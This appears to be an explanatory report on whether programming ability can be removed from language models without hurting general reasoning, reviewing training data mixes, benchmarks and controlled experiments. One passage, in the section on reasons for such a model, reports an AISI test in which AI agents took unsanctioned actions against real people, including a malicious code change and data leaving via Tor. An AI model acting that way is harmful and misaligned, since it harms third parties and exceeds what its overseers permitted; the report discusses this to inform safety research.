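# Coding ability and general reasoning in language models: can one be removed without the other?

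## What is being asked, and why someone would want a capable model that cannot program

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns its skills from the text its developers train it on, and nearly all developers include a good deal of computer code in that text. The model learns to program from this code, and many researchers believe it also learns to reason from it: to follow an argument through several steps, keep track of what has changed, and solve problems in mathematics or planning that contain no code.

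If general reasoning depends on programming skill, a developer who wants a model that cannot program has to accept one that also reasons worse. Otherwise, the developer can leave programming out with little effect on the model's other abilities, much as they could leave out Norwegian. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a more general question as unanswered: whether filtering one domain out of the training data has substantial unintended effects on a model's abilities in another.

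### How developers make a language model, and how much code goes in

Language models are trained in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents all of them for a family of six open models, and the outline is typical. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the computing power. The model starts with random parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. It receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. A shorter stage, mid-training, repeats the process on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully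 chosen material, with more weight on reasoning, coding and long documents.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow a user's requests. Instruction tuning (also called "supervised fine-tuning") trains it further on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, for instance with a search engine or in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer). A program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to favour successful ones. Most developers do instruction tuning before reinforcement learning, though the K2 Team finished its flagship model with a round of instruction tuning.

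Code can enter at every stage, but the bulk of it arrives in pretraining. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, put its usual share there at roughly 10 to 30 per cent. Many developers publish only a total token count, so firm figures come from the few who open their books:

- *Olmo 3* (2025), on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives 6.89 per cent, or 409 billion tokens of GitHub code out of 5.93 trillion. The institute had only 137 billion such tokens to start from and repeated them about three times over, while it cut its web text by almost half.
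- *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), on the model Soofi S, gives 14.6 per cent for the first and longest phase of pretraining and 16.4 per cent for the second, for which the developers kept their best material.
- The recipe from which the K2 Team derived its production runs had 13.4 per cent source code and another 11.6 per cent machine-written programming problems and solutions. Together they make a quarter of everything.

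These figures do not compare exactly, because some teams count only programs and others include tutorials in which code and explanation alternate.

### Three questions inside the word "entangled"

People who call coding and reasoning entangled may be making any of three claims. The first is transfer, which means that training on code raises a model's scores on tasks without code. The second is a shared mechanism, which means that a finished model uses the same internal parts to write a program and to solve a word problem. The third is learnability, which means that a model that reasons well but has never seen a program needs very little instruction before it can write one.

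A grocer's sum shows how the answers can differ. The grocer has 12 crates of apples, sells 5 and takes delivery of 20. A programmer would write this as `x = 12`, `x = x - 5`, `x = x + 20`, and either way the total is 27. Suppose a developer trains two models, identical except that only one saw programs, and both do the grocer's sum equally well because ordinary arithmetic problems taught them to keep a running total. Transfer is then zero. But the model that saw programs may use the same parts to keep the total in both versions, so that deleting those parts to stop it from following `x` would also ruin its ability to do the grocer's sum. In that case, sharing is full. The model that never saw a program may need only one sentence, explaining that `=` means "now becomes", to follow `x` correctly, which would make learnability very high.

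Other combinations are just as possible. Programming tutorials might improve a model's arithmetic because they contain step-by-step explanations in English, while separate parts of the model handle the notation of the programming language Python. A developer could then remove those parts without affecting the arithmetic, even though the code data had helped to build it. Learnability also depends on the task. A model can't work out the names of the functions in a particular software library by reasoning alone, so it has to read them somewhere.

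The more that training on code improves general reasoning, the more reasoning ability a developer loses by leaving code out of the training data. If coding and reasoning share a mechanism, removing coding ability after training is likely to damage reasoning too. How easily the model can later learn to program determines how long either measure lasts, and I suspect this question gets less attention than it deserves.

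*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, sets a gold standard for removing a capability: restoring it should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. For programming, that standard may be weaker than it sounds. If a model that reasons well can learn to program from a few pages of instruction, creating the skill takes little effort too, and even a perfect removal would not delay its return for long. *K2-Horizon* gives a hint of this. When the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to turn two of its smaller models into coding specialists, starting from a version already trained in mathematics worked better than starting from the general one. The team gives no figures for this, but it suggests that skill in mathematics makes coding easier to learn.

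### Reasons for wanting such a model

Limiting what a system can do is an established idea in AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats a system's generality as something developers can restrict, along with its autonomy and intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering training data seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Programming is a very broad domain, which suggests that filtering could work on it, but it also overlaps with more of what a developer wants to keep.

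Preventing hacking is the most obvious reason to want a capable model that cannot program. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (16 November 2026) reported that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had traced a fully automated attack to an AI system called exploit_agent. The tools were fast and succeeded on their own, but they left noisy forensic traces. The public tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did, 177 of them in 2026 up to 17 November. In 79 of those 177, the AI carried out attack work with some or complete autonomy, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025. The tracker counts published reports, so some of the rise may reflect closer attention. Developers now mostly respond by blocking hacking requests and leave general programming skill in place.

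AI research also depends on programming, because researchers test ideas by writing and running code. A model that programs well can therefore take over part of the work of building its successor, which can then take over more. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that this becomes a runaway loop, leaving very little calendar time to notice problems and react. Parts of the loop already exist. Other models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data, and the K2 Team deliberately trained its models on research tasks, including data-science competitions and proofs from machine-learning theory. This falls far short of a runaway loop, and much of the machine-written text required no programming to write, but the research tasks do train the skill that the argument is about.

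Another reason to want a model that cannot program is to limit the harm it could do when it acts on computers with nobody watching each step. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions on its own, had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. According to figures from AISI quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, the institute ran one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. AISI had switched off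 the usual safety filters, so the rate does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. An agent that cannot write code cannot write malicious code, even if its judgement fails, though it could still send a misleading email.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that people want models that can program. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its update on technical safeguards, uses coding as its example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, because the skill is highly valuable for legitimate work but can also be misused in cyber operations. Shah and colleagues warn that removing a dangerous capability outright may harm beneficial uses too much to be practical, and that it has also proved technically hard to achieve.

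Defenders need the skill as much as attackers do, because they have to find flaws in software and write the repairs. Shah and colleagues list rapid patching of critical infrastructure as one way to prepare society for AI hacking. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, through a programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

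Removing programming from one model does little to prevent hacking unless that model is well ahead of the free ones, because hackers can use those instead. K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model that is free to download and small enough for consumer hardware, solves 91 per cent of the problems on a standard test of short Python programs. This objection is much weaker when the worry is about a model acting unsupervised, because the danger then comes from the developer's own model, whatever other models are available.

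Shah and colleagues describe a compromise in which the public gets a model without some capability X (Model[no-X]) and users who pass a review get a version with it (Model[with-X]). If X were programming, which is a large part of what customers now pay for, the review would have to admit a great many people. The arrangement makes most sense where the public version has many uses that don't require code, such as tutoring, translation or medical advice.

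### Grades of programming skill

"Cannot program" can mean several things. A model might be able to read code and predict its output but not write any. It might write a short function, a self-contained piece of code that does one job, but fail in a real software project, where fixing a bug means finding a few lines among thousands of files. Or it might be unable to use any programming language but still describe an algorithm in English, such as finding a name in an alphabetical list by opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. Someone who knows Python can turn that description into a program in a minute.

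A model can do well at one of these grades and poorly at another. Before instruction tuning, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 scores 65.8 per cent on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, 36.0 per cent on a version of the test in other programming languages, and 2.0 per cent on contest-style problems from the website LeetCode. Its developers also test code reading by having the model predict a program's inputs or outputs. They regard this as a distinct ability but leave it out of their average coding score because the results are too noisy.

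Which coding abilities would have to be removed depends on the reason for removing them. Finding a weakness in someone else's software starts with reading code. An agent needs roughly the same skill to tamper with a live project as to repair one. A good description of an algorithm may be enough to speed up AI research a lot, since the researchers can write the code themselves.

### The main tests, and what a score means

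Five tests recur throughout the research on this subject.

- HumanEval has 164 Python tasks, each with a description in English and a set of tests that the model's code must pass. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) describes them as ranging from basic control structures to complex algorithms.
- MBPP, short for "Mostly Basic Python Problems", consists of short exercises at a beginner's level.
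- SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from open-source projects, which the model must fix by changing the project's code.
- GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems in arithmetic, much like the grocer's.
- MATH is a set of harder problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions.

GSM8K and MBPP no longer separate the strongest models. The K2-Horizon flagship scored 95.1 per cent on GSM8K and 93.8 per cent on MBPP before its final training stages. Both benchmarks are still informative for small models that researchers can afford to train many times. The smallest K2-Horizon model scored about 53 per cent on each.

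Coding scores usually take the form "pass@k", the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. Simply making k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed making a larger number n and calculating from those. With c correct attempts among the n, the formula, as *PythonSaga* (2024) restates it, is

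pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

If a model solves a problem in 5 of 100 attempts, its pass@1 is 5 per cent. The chance that 10 attempts drawn at random from those 100 all fail is C(95, 10) / C(100, 10), or about 0.584, so pass@10 is about 42 per cent. Pass@50 is about 97 per cent. Treating the attempts as independent gives only 40 per cent for pass@10 (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

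The difference between a pass@1 of 5 per cent and a pass@10 of 42 per cent matters to anyone who wants a model that cannot program, because a user who can run the tests can let the model try ten times and keep whatever works. But a benchmark's overall pass@1 is an average over problems, so it doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. A model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 5 per cent, but its pass@10 is still 5 per cent.

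A very low score can also mislead. In the Olmo 3 comparisons, Granite 3.3 8B scores 0.0 on HumanEval, but 48.5 on MBPP and 22.3 on HumanEval's problems in other programming languages. A model that could not program would not get those other two scores. It is more likely that its HumanEval answers were not in the format the test software expected.

The same comparisons show that a model can be ahead of another in arithmetic reasoning and well behind it in programming. OLMo 2 32B scores 77.6 on GSM8K to Marin 32B's 69.1, but only 29.4 on HumanEval to Marin's 52.3. However, the two models differ in their whole training recipe, so comparing the finished models cannot isolate what the code in either recipe contributed.

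## How to compare models trained with and without code fairly

The belief that language models learn to reason from code took hold in 2022, when people outside OpenAI tried to explain why its newer models were so much better than GPT-3. They were comparing finished models, but finding out what code contributes requires an experiment in which only the code changes. This is hard to arrange because adding code to the training data always means that the model either sees less ordinary text or trains for longer.

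### How the belief began

OpenAI trained the original GPT-3, released in 2020, on web pages, books and Wikipedia. By mid-2022 it had models that were far better at multi-step problems, provided they wrote out the intermediate steps before answering (chain-of-thought). Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to work out from public information where this ability came from, in a blog post later republished elsewhere as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023). They thought it was "likely to be a magical side product of training on code".

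The idea that training on code gives models chain-of-thought reasoning came largely from a process of elimination. The two big changes since GPT-3 were instruction tuning and training on code. An intermediate model, text-davinci-001, had instruction tuning but presumably little code, and it was still poor at chain-of-thought, which left code as the main candidate. Google's PaLM, which had some code in its training data, could also do chain-of-thought. Programming also seemed like relevant practice, since writing a procedure means breaking a task into steps.

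Fu and colleagues cautioned that all of this was correlation. Their post also lists other changes that weaken their argument by elimination. The newer models had training data up to 2021, while GPT-3's web text stopped in 2019, and they accepted much longer inputs. OpenAI had probably not built them from the original GPT-3.

The post also drew on *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford project usually called HELM, which tested 30 models under the same conditions. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 52.1 per cent of the word problems in GSM8K, compared with 35.0 per cent for text-davinci-002, which HELM counted as a text model. No other model solved more than 16 per cent. The code models also led on artificial reasoning puzzles written in plain English, where code-davinci-002 scored 72.7 per cent, text-davinci-002 65.1, and the next text model, OPT, 29.4.

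This evidence is weaker than it looks if, as Fu and colleagues report, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by instruction-tuning code-davinci-002. In that case, the two leaders are the same model before and after tuning, and the large gap in HELM is between one OpenAI lineage and everyone else's models. That lineage was trained on plenty of code, but it also had OpenAI's other improvements.

The same problem affects *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (Madaan, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which tested OpenAI's models on everyday tasks with structured answers. In one task, the model receives a goal, such as serving pies on a plate, and a jumbled list of steps, and must work out which steps depend on which. The researchers rewrote each problem as an unfinished Python program, with the steps as objects and the dependencies as links between them, and had the model complete it.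 With these prompts, code-davinci-002 beat text-davinci-002 on most measures, although the tasks don't involve software.

Madaan and colleagues then tested both models with both formats. When the pie problem and others like it were written as text, the code model found 44.0 per cent of the correct links and the text model 41.5. When they were written in Python, the figures were 55.4 and 48.3. So most of the code model's lead on this task appeared only when the questions were written as code. On another task, drawing a diagram of an argument, the code model was well ahead in both formats. But the "text model" here is text-davinci-002 again, so neither result shows how a model trained without code would do. The researchers also warn that OpenAI had not fully described the training data of any of these models.

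Other papers drew similar conclusions from evidence that was also incomplete. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes an open model for programming, reports strong scores on HELM's reasoning tasks and speculates that the mixture of code and English may explain them. Kim and Schuster (2023) found that GPT-3.5 could keep track of objects as a text described changes to them, while GPT-3 apparently could not, and suggested that code might be the reason. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that nobody could confirm this because OpenAI kept the training data secret.

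Using open models solves the secrecy problem but not the others. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of code from the effect of more training. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen raise this problem in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). Comparing only two models also can't show whether a little code has as much effect as a lot.

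### Coding and reasoning scores rise together

Models that are good at coding tend to be good at reasoning too, as we would expect if the two are entangled. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models' published scores on five tests: GSM8K and MATH, which test mathematics; HumanEval, which tests coding; MMLU, a broad knowledge exam; and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. That sum captured 90 per cent of all the variation, whereas it would have captured roughly 20 per cent if the tests were unrelated. This means that we can predict the HumanEval score of one of these models fairly well from how good it is overall.

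Part of the reason is that newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each test, the share fell to 77 per cent. The most closely correlated tests were then GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.90. Krakauer's sample of nineteen models is small, but larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the figure at 65.6 per cent.

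Some analyses find that programming is partly separate from general ability. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), three components explain about 97 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores, and they emphasise general ability, reasoning and programming respectively. Some models are evidently better or worse at code than their general ability would suggest.

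A correlation between coding and reasoning scores across models doesn't show that reasoning needs coding. A company with more computing power, better data and better engineers will produce a model that is better at both, whether or not either skill helps the other. Similarly, pupils who do well in French tend to do well in chemistry, but that doesn't show that dropping French would hurt their chemistry. The models also aren't independent. Krakauer notes that developers train them on overlapping web text and work to improve their scores on the same well-known tests. At least six of the 29 models studied in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) belong to OpenAI's GPT-3 line.

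Nearly every strong model was trained on code, so correlations among these models cannot show how a model trained without code would perform.

### An experiment with too many differences

To separate cause from correlation, researchers have to train the models themselves. Ma, Liu and colleagues did this in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2024), a useful example of how such an experiment can go wrong.

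They took an existing Chinese model, PanGu, in two sizes, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on text only. Ma and colleagues then trained a new model, CodePanGu, with 2.6 billion parameters. It received 100 gigabytes of text, chosen to match the smaller PanGu's data, and about 50 gigabytes of Python on top. These are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly:

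| Test | PanGu 2.6B (text) | PanGu 13B (text) | CodePanGu 2.6B (text and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic exam | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese judicial exam | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Judging whether code answers a question | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

Ma and colleagues concluded that mixing code into pretraining significantly improves general reasoning. CodePanGu, which was trained on text and code, beat PanGu, a text model of the same size, on every test. But as Petty and colleagues point out, CodePanGu was trained on about 42 billion tokens, nearly 60 per cent more than PanGu's roughly 26.5 billion. More training usually improves a model, whatever the extra material is. The two models also differed in their number of attention heads (components that relate one part of a text to another) and in some training software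 settings. To isolate the effect of code, Ma and colleagues would have needed another model trained on 42 billion tokens of text alone.

Even the token counts are not quite comparable. PanGu's vocabulary has 40,000 entries and CodePanGu's has 130,044, so the two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. A fair comparison uses the same vocabulary for both models.

The gains are also less certain than they look. All three logic scores are multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions and that CodePanGu got nine right and the smaller PanGu eight. A difference of one question is very weak evidence. Yet the paper gives a p-value of about four in a million, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce such a result. Ma and colleagues ran the significance test on the models' "predicted scores", so it may show only that the two models produce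 different numbers, as almost any two models would. The rise of about four points on analogies is more interesting, though the larger text model scores within a point of CodePanGu.

They also stress that CodePanGu mostly beats a text model five times its size, the 13-billion-parameter PanGu. But if that model was also trained on about 26.5 billion tokens, as Petty and colleagues report, it had only two tokens per parameter, compared with about 16 for CodePanGu. With so little training text, the larger model would have had little chance to benefit from its size.

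Longpre and colleagues (2024) made a similar mistake in the other direction. They removed code from a model's training data and found that the model got worse at answering questions in several domains. According to Petty and colleagues, they did not control for the total amount of data, so the model without code also had less training. The result gives developers reason to expect worse performance if they remove code without replacing it, but it does not show that code was better than whatever could have replaced it.

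### Two designs that isolate the effect of code

Petty and colleagues use two designs that avoid these problems. Both start from a model trained on text alone and describe the mixture by m, the share of code in it.

In a fixed-budget comparison, the total number of tokens stays the same and code displaces text:

N_code = m × N_total

N_text = (1 − m) × N_total

In an additive comparison, the amount of text stays the same and the total grows to make room for the code:

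N_total = N_text / (1 − m)

Petty and colleagues start from 132 billion tokens. At 25 per cent code, the fixed-budget model gets 33 billion tokens of code and 99 billion of text. The additive model gets all 132 billion tokens of text, and its total is 132 / 0.75 = 176 billion, which leaves 44 billion for code. Since this model trains for longer, Petty and colleagues also train a control model on the same total with no code in it. That makes four models:

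| Model | Text (billion tokens) | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| Fixed budget, 25% code | 99 | 33 | 132 |
| Additive, 25% code | 132 | 44 | 176 |
| Longer text only | 176 | 0 | 176 |

The first two rows apply to a developer who can do only a certain amount of training, has plenty of text, and wants to know what they would lose by replacing code with more text. Many developers are in this position, including the Allen Institute for AI, which had web text to spare for Olmo 3.

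Comparing the text-only model with the additive one is useful to a developer who has run out of good text. Without code, their training run would be shorter, and the comparison shows how much performance they would lose in total. Part of that loss comes from the shorter run itself, and the longer text-only model shows how large that part is. If the longer text-only model does as well as the additive model, the benefit came from extra training and any decent text would have served. Comparing these two models also holds the training budget fixed, at 176 billion tokens, and this comparison is missing from Ma and colleagues' experiment.

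The two designs are most useful together. When a fixed-budget model gets worse at something, such as general knowledge, the code may have interfered with that knowledge, or the model may have been trained on fewer facts. The additive model is trained on as much text as the text-only one, so if its general knowledge is intact, the fixed-budget model's decline came from the missing text.

This matters a great deal at high values of m. In the fixed-budget design, Petty and colleagues go up to 90 per cent code, which leaves only 13.2 billion tokens of text. They warn that such a model may do badly simply because it struggles to understand the question. They stop the additive design at 50 per cent code, where the total has doubled to 264 billion tokens. In both designs, they find that code helps with some tasks and harms others.

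Neither design settles what kind of text should replace code. Petty and colleagues use C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. A developer who replaced code with mathematics or textbooks might lose less, or nothing.

### What to check in a study

Researchers should train each model more than once, because every model starts from random parameters and two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different scores. If those scores differ by two points, a one-point gain isn't evidence that code helped. Petty and colleagues train five models for every data mixture, while Ma and colleagues compare single models. Repeating runs takes a lot of computation. Petty and colleagues estimate that repeating their pretraining would take 750 days on one of Google's AI chips, even though their models are tiny by current standards.

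Chance also matters when a study uses many tests, because some scores will rise with the share of code by luck alone. Petty and colleagues use BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, but leave out the ones about code. They fit a line to each task's scores to measure how steeply they rise or fall as m increases. They then shuffle the values of m at random within each task and fit the lines again. The shuffled data show how steep the lines get when code has no effect, so only slopes clearly steeper than these count as evidence. Without a step like this, a study's five most improved tasks are weak evidence that code helped.

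Studies also define code differently, which can decide the result. Ma and colleagues add only Python. Petty and colleagues use GitHub files in many languages, which contain English comments explaining what the programs do. They suspect that pairing code with explanations may account for some of the benefit. Their text comes from C4, whose filters probably let some code through. "No code" in such a study therefore means very little code, which is fine for measuring transfer but not for testing whether a model could program without ever having seen a program.

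Scores near chance are especially weak evidence, because a comparison can't show what code contributes to a task that no model can do. The last test in Ma and colleagues' table asks whether a piece of code answers a question correctly, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The models scored 47.0, 46.9 and 50.5. With 604 questions, luck alone would typically move a guesser's score by about two points in either direction. The apparent gain from code is a move from slightly below chance to about chance. On the judicial exam, where guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, scores of 27.0 and 28.7 are not much better.

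Percentage gains can also mislead, because a reader who mistakes them for a difference in points will badly misjudge the size of the effect. Madaan and colleagues report that code-davinci-002 scored 63.0 on a test of tracking objects through a process, 74 per cent higher than the 36.1 scored by Curie, a smaller text model. The absolute difference is 27 points, and not all of it reflects reasoning, because Curie often failed to give its answer in the required format. Relative gains also look larger when the starting score is low. On a test of writing Python, CodePanGu's output overlapped with the reference answers almost ten times as much as PanGu's did, but the score rose only from 0.5 to 5.1 on a scale of 100.

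Finally, a result from small models may not hold for large ones. Petty and colleagues' models have about 374 million parameters, and those of Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), who also hold total data constant, have up to about 2.8 billion. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on more than a hundred times as many tokens as Petty and colleagues' text-only baseline. Small models are good enough for measuring simple skills such as arithmetic, but they cannot follow complicated instructions or work through long problems, whether or not they were trained on code. Fu and colleagues thought code made the difference on long problems.

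## Effects of code data on language, knowledge and everyday reasoning

In small models, replacing some of the training text with code raises scores on short tests of everyday reasoning by a few points at most, and tends to reduce factual knowledge slightly. The effects on particular skills are larger and can be good or bad. For example, models trained on more code are better at translating sentences into logical notation but worse at turning active sentences into passive ones.

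Code looks considerably more valuable than this in the broadest set of experiments on the subject.

### Four ways to combine text and code

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, trained 64 models at the AI company Cohere, each with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Their text came from SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. They removed everything from GitHub and from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, which left 503 billion tokens. Most of their code came from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed GitHub files.

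They compared four training orders:

- **Text only:** 400 billion tokens of text.
- **Even mix:** half text and half code throughout.
- **Mix, then text:** an even mix for 200 billion tokens, then text for another 200 billion.
- **Code, then text:** code for 200 billion tokens, then text for another 200 billion.

The "text" in the second half of the last two orders was 10 per cent code. Aryabumi and colleagues kept some in to avoid too abrupt a change and to preserve whatever the code had taught. These are the scores of the 470-million-parameter models, with the Python column giving average pass@1 on HumanEval and MBPP:

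| Training order | Text (billion tokens) | Code | Reasoning | Knowledge | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 | 0 | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Even mix | 200 | 200 | 51.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Mix, then text | 280 | 120 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Code, then text | 180 | 220 | 53.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 |

All four models saw the same number of tokens, so this comparison avoids the main flaw in Ma and colleagues' experiment. In relative terms, the mix-then-text model scored 8.2 per cent higher than the text-only model in reasoning (4.0 points) and 4.2 per cent higher in knowledge (0.4 points). The code-then-text model scored 8.8 per cent higher in reasoning (4.3 points). The twelvefold improvement in programming reported in the abstract is a rise from 0.4 to 4.8 per cent.

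Only one of the three models trained with code beat the text-only model on knowledge, and the even-mix model did clearly worse.

### Most of the gain disappears by the end of training

Aryabumi and colleagues finished pretraining with a short stage on better material, which they call a cooldown. It consisted of 40 billion tokens of high-quality text, mathematics, instructions and code, with code making up a fifth. All four models went through it:

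| Training order | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Knowledge before | Knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 54.1 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Even mix | 51.8 | 53.2 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| Mix, then text | 53.0 | 54.9 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Code, then text | 53.3 | 52.1 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

After the cooldown, the mix-then-text model led the text-only model by 0.8 points in reasoning, down from 4.0, and trailed it slightly in knowledge. The code-then-text model fell from the best reasoning score to the worst.

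The text-only model gained 5.1 points in reasoning from the cooldown, far more than any of the other models. One possible reason is that the cooldown included the first code it was trained on. This code amounted to only 8 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of its training, but it raised the model's Python score from 0.4 to 4.4. A small amount of code may provide most of the benefit to reasoning too.

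Another possibility is that the text-only model's score of 49.0 was unluckily low. A separate experiment supports this. Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models on 200 billion tokens each, with different shares of code. The best at reasoning, with 25 per cent code, beat the model without code by 3.4 per cent. A half-code model scored 52.0 after 200 billion tokens, so the 25 per cent model must have scored at least that, and the model without code at least 52.0 / 1.034, or 50.3. That is higher than the text-only model's score after twice as much training. Unless the two experiments averaged different tests, the headline figures use an unusually low baseline. With a baseline of 50.3, the gain would be about 5 per cent instead of 8.2 per cent.

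Repeating the runs would settle this, but Aryabumi and colleagues report no repeats. They also trained the text-only model in one stage and the two best models in two stages, so the switch between stages could explain part of the difference.

Someone who wants a model that cannot program would also leave code out of the cooldown. Aryabumi and colleagues tried a code-free cooldown on the mix-then-text model. Its reasoning score did not improve, and its knowledge score rose by 3.1 per cent. When the cooldown included code, reasoning rose by 3.6 per cent and knowledge by 10.1 per cent. They also trained a model with no code at any stage, but they left it out of their main results and reported its score only on the GSM8K word problems.

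### What the reasoning tests measure

The reasoning score is an average of up to eleven tests, most of them short questions about common sense or a passage of text. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. In StoryCloze and HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a story or a description. In WinoGrande, it identifies what an ambiguous word refers to, and ARC-Easy consists of simple school science questions. People can answer most of these questions in one step, so the tests provide very little evidence about Fu and colleagues' original idea that code teaches models to work through long problems.

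Most of the reasoning tasks offer two to four answers, so guessing would score 25 to 50 per cent on each. The model that had so far trained only on code scored 44.7, not far below the text-only model's 49.0. Making the mix-then-text model six times larger raised its reasoning score by just 5.3 per cent, while its knowledge score nearly tripled. Because the reasoning average rose so little with size, it is a poor measure of general reasoning.

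Aryabumi and colleagues also used another language model, Command-R+, to compare the models' answers to 200 open-ended prompts unrelated to code. Before the cooldown, the models trained with code won by 6.6 percentage points. With 200 prompts, chance alone would typically produce a margin of about seven points either way. After the cooldown, the mix-then-text model beat the text-only model by 37.7 per cent to 33.7, while the even-mix model lost to it by 32.7 to 35.7. Both margins are also well within what chance would produce.

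### How much code, and what counts as code

Aryabumi and colleagues' cleanest test is the one that varies the share of code, because each model trained in a single stage on the same number of tokens. Reasoning scores were highest at 25 per cent code, held up until 75 per cent, and at 100 per cent were 18.3 per cent lower than with no code. Knowledge scores fell as soon as code replaced text, by 3.4 per cent at a quarter code, 31 per cent at three-quarters and 86 per cent with code alone. The Python score rose steadily with the share of code, from zero with no code.

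On these figures, leaving code out of a small model's training data lowers its reasoning score by at most 3.4 per cent, or less than two points, and slightly increases its knowledge.

Even that small loss may not be due to programs, because Aryabumi and colleagues also count HTML, CSS and Markdown as code. These are languages for laying out pages and documents. More than half of this material was Markdown, which is often used for instructions and documentation in ordinary English. The code-then-text model began with 200 billion tokens of "code", 40 billion of which were in these layout languages.

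They also looked at which kinds of code are most useful, starting from models trained only on GitHub programs. Replacing a fifth of the programs with markup raised reasoning by 2.8 per cent. Replacing 15 per cent with GitHub issues, StackExchange threads and notebooks, which mix code with explanation, raised it by 6.3 per cent. Both changes lowered the Python score. But a model trained only on programs has seen little English, so adding almost anything with English in it ought to help.

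The best substitute was a set of machine-written Python problems with formally verified solutions. When these made up a tenth of the training data, the reasoning score rose by 9 per cent and the Python score by 45 per cent. The set contained only 3.2 billion tokens, so training must have repeated each problem about six times. In the mix-then-text recipe, the same problems raised the reasoning score by only 2 per cent, or about one point. A small amount of carefully made code can therefore greatly improve programming while adding little to the reasoning of a model that already has plenty of text.

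### Skills that improve and skills that get worse

An average can hide large changes in particular skills. Petty and colleagues looked for these in both the fixed-budget and the additive design.

Petty and colleagues were especially interested in whether code helps a model combine familiar parts in new ways. In one of their tests, COGS, the model translates English sentences into logic. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", it has to write a formula for an act of eating, with the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. They fine-tuned each model on examples and then tested it on new combinations. Some were easy, such as using "hedgehog" as a subject when the model had seen it only as an object. Others were hard, such as attaching a phrase like "on the mat" to the subject when the examples had attached such phrases only to objects.

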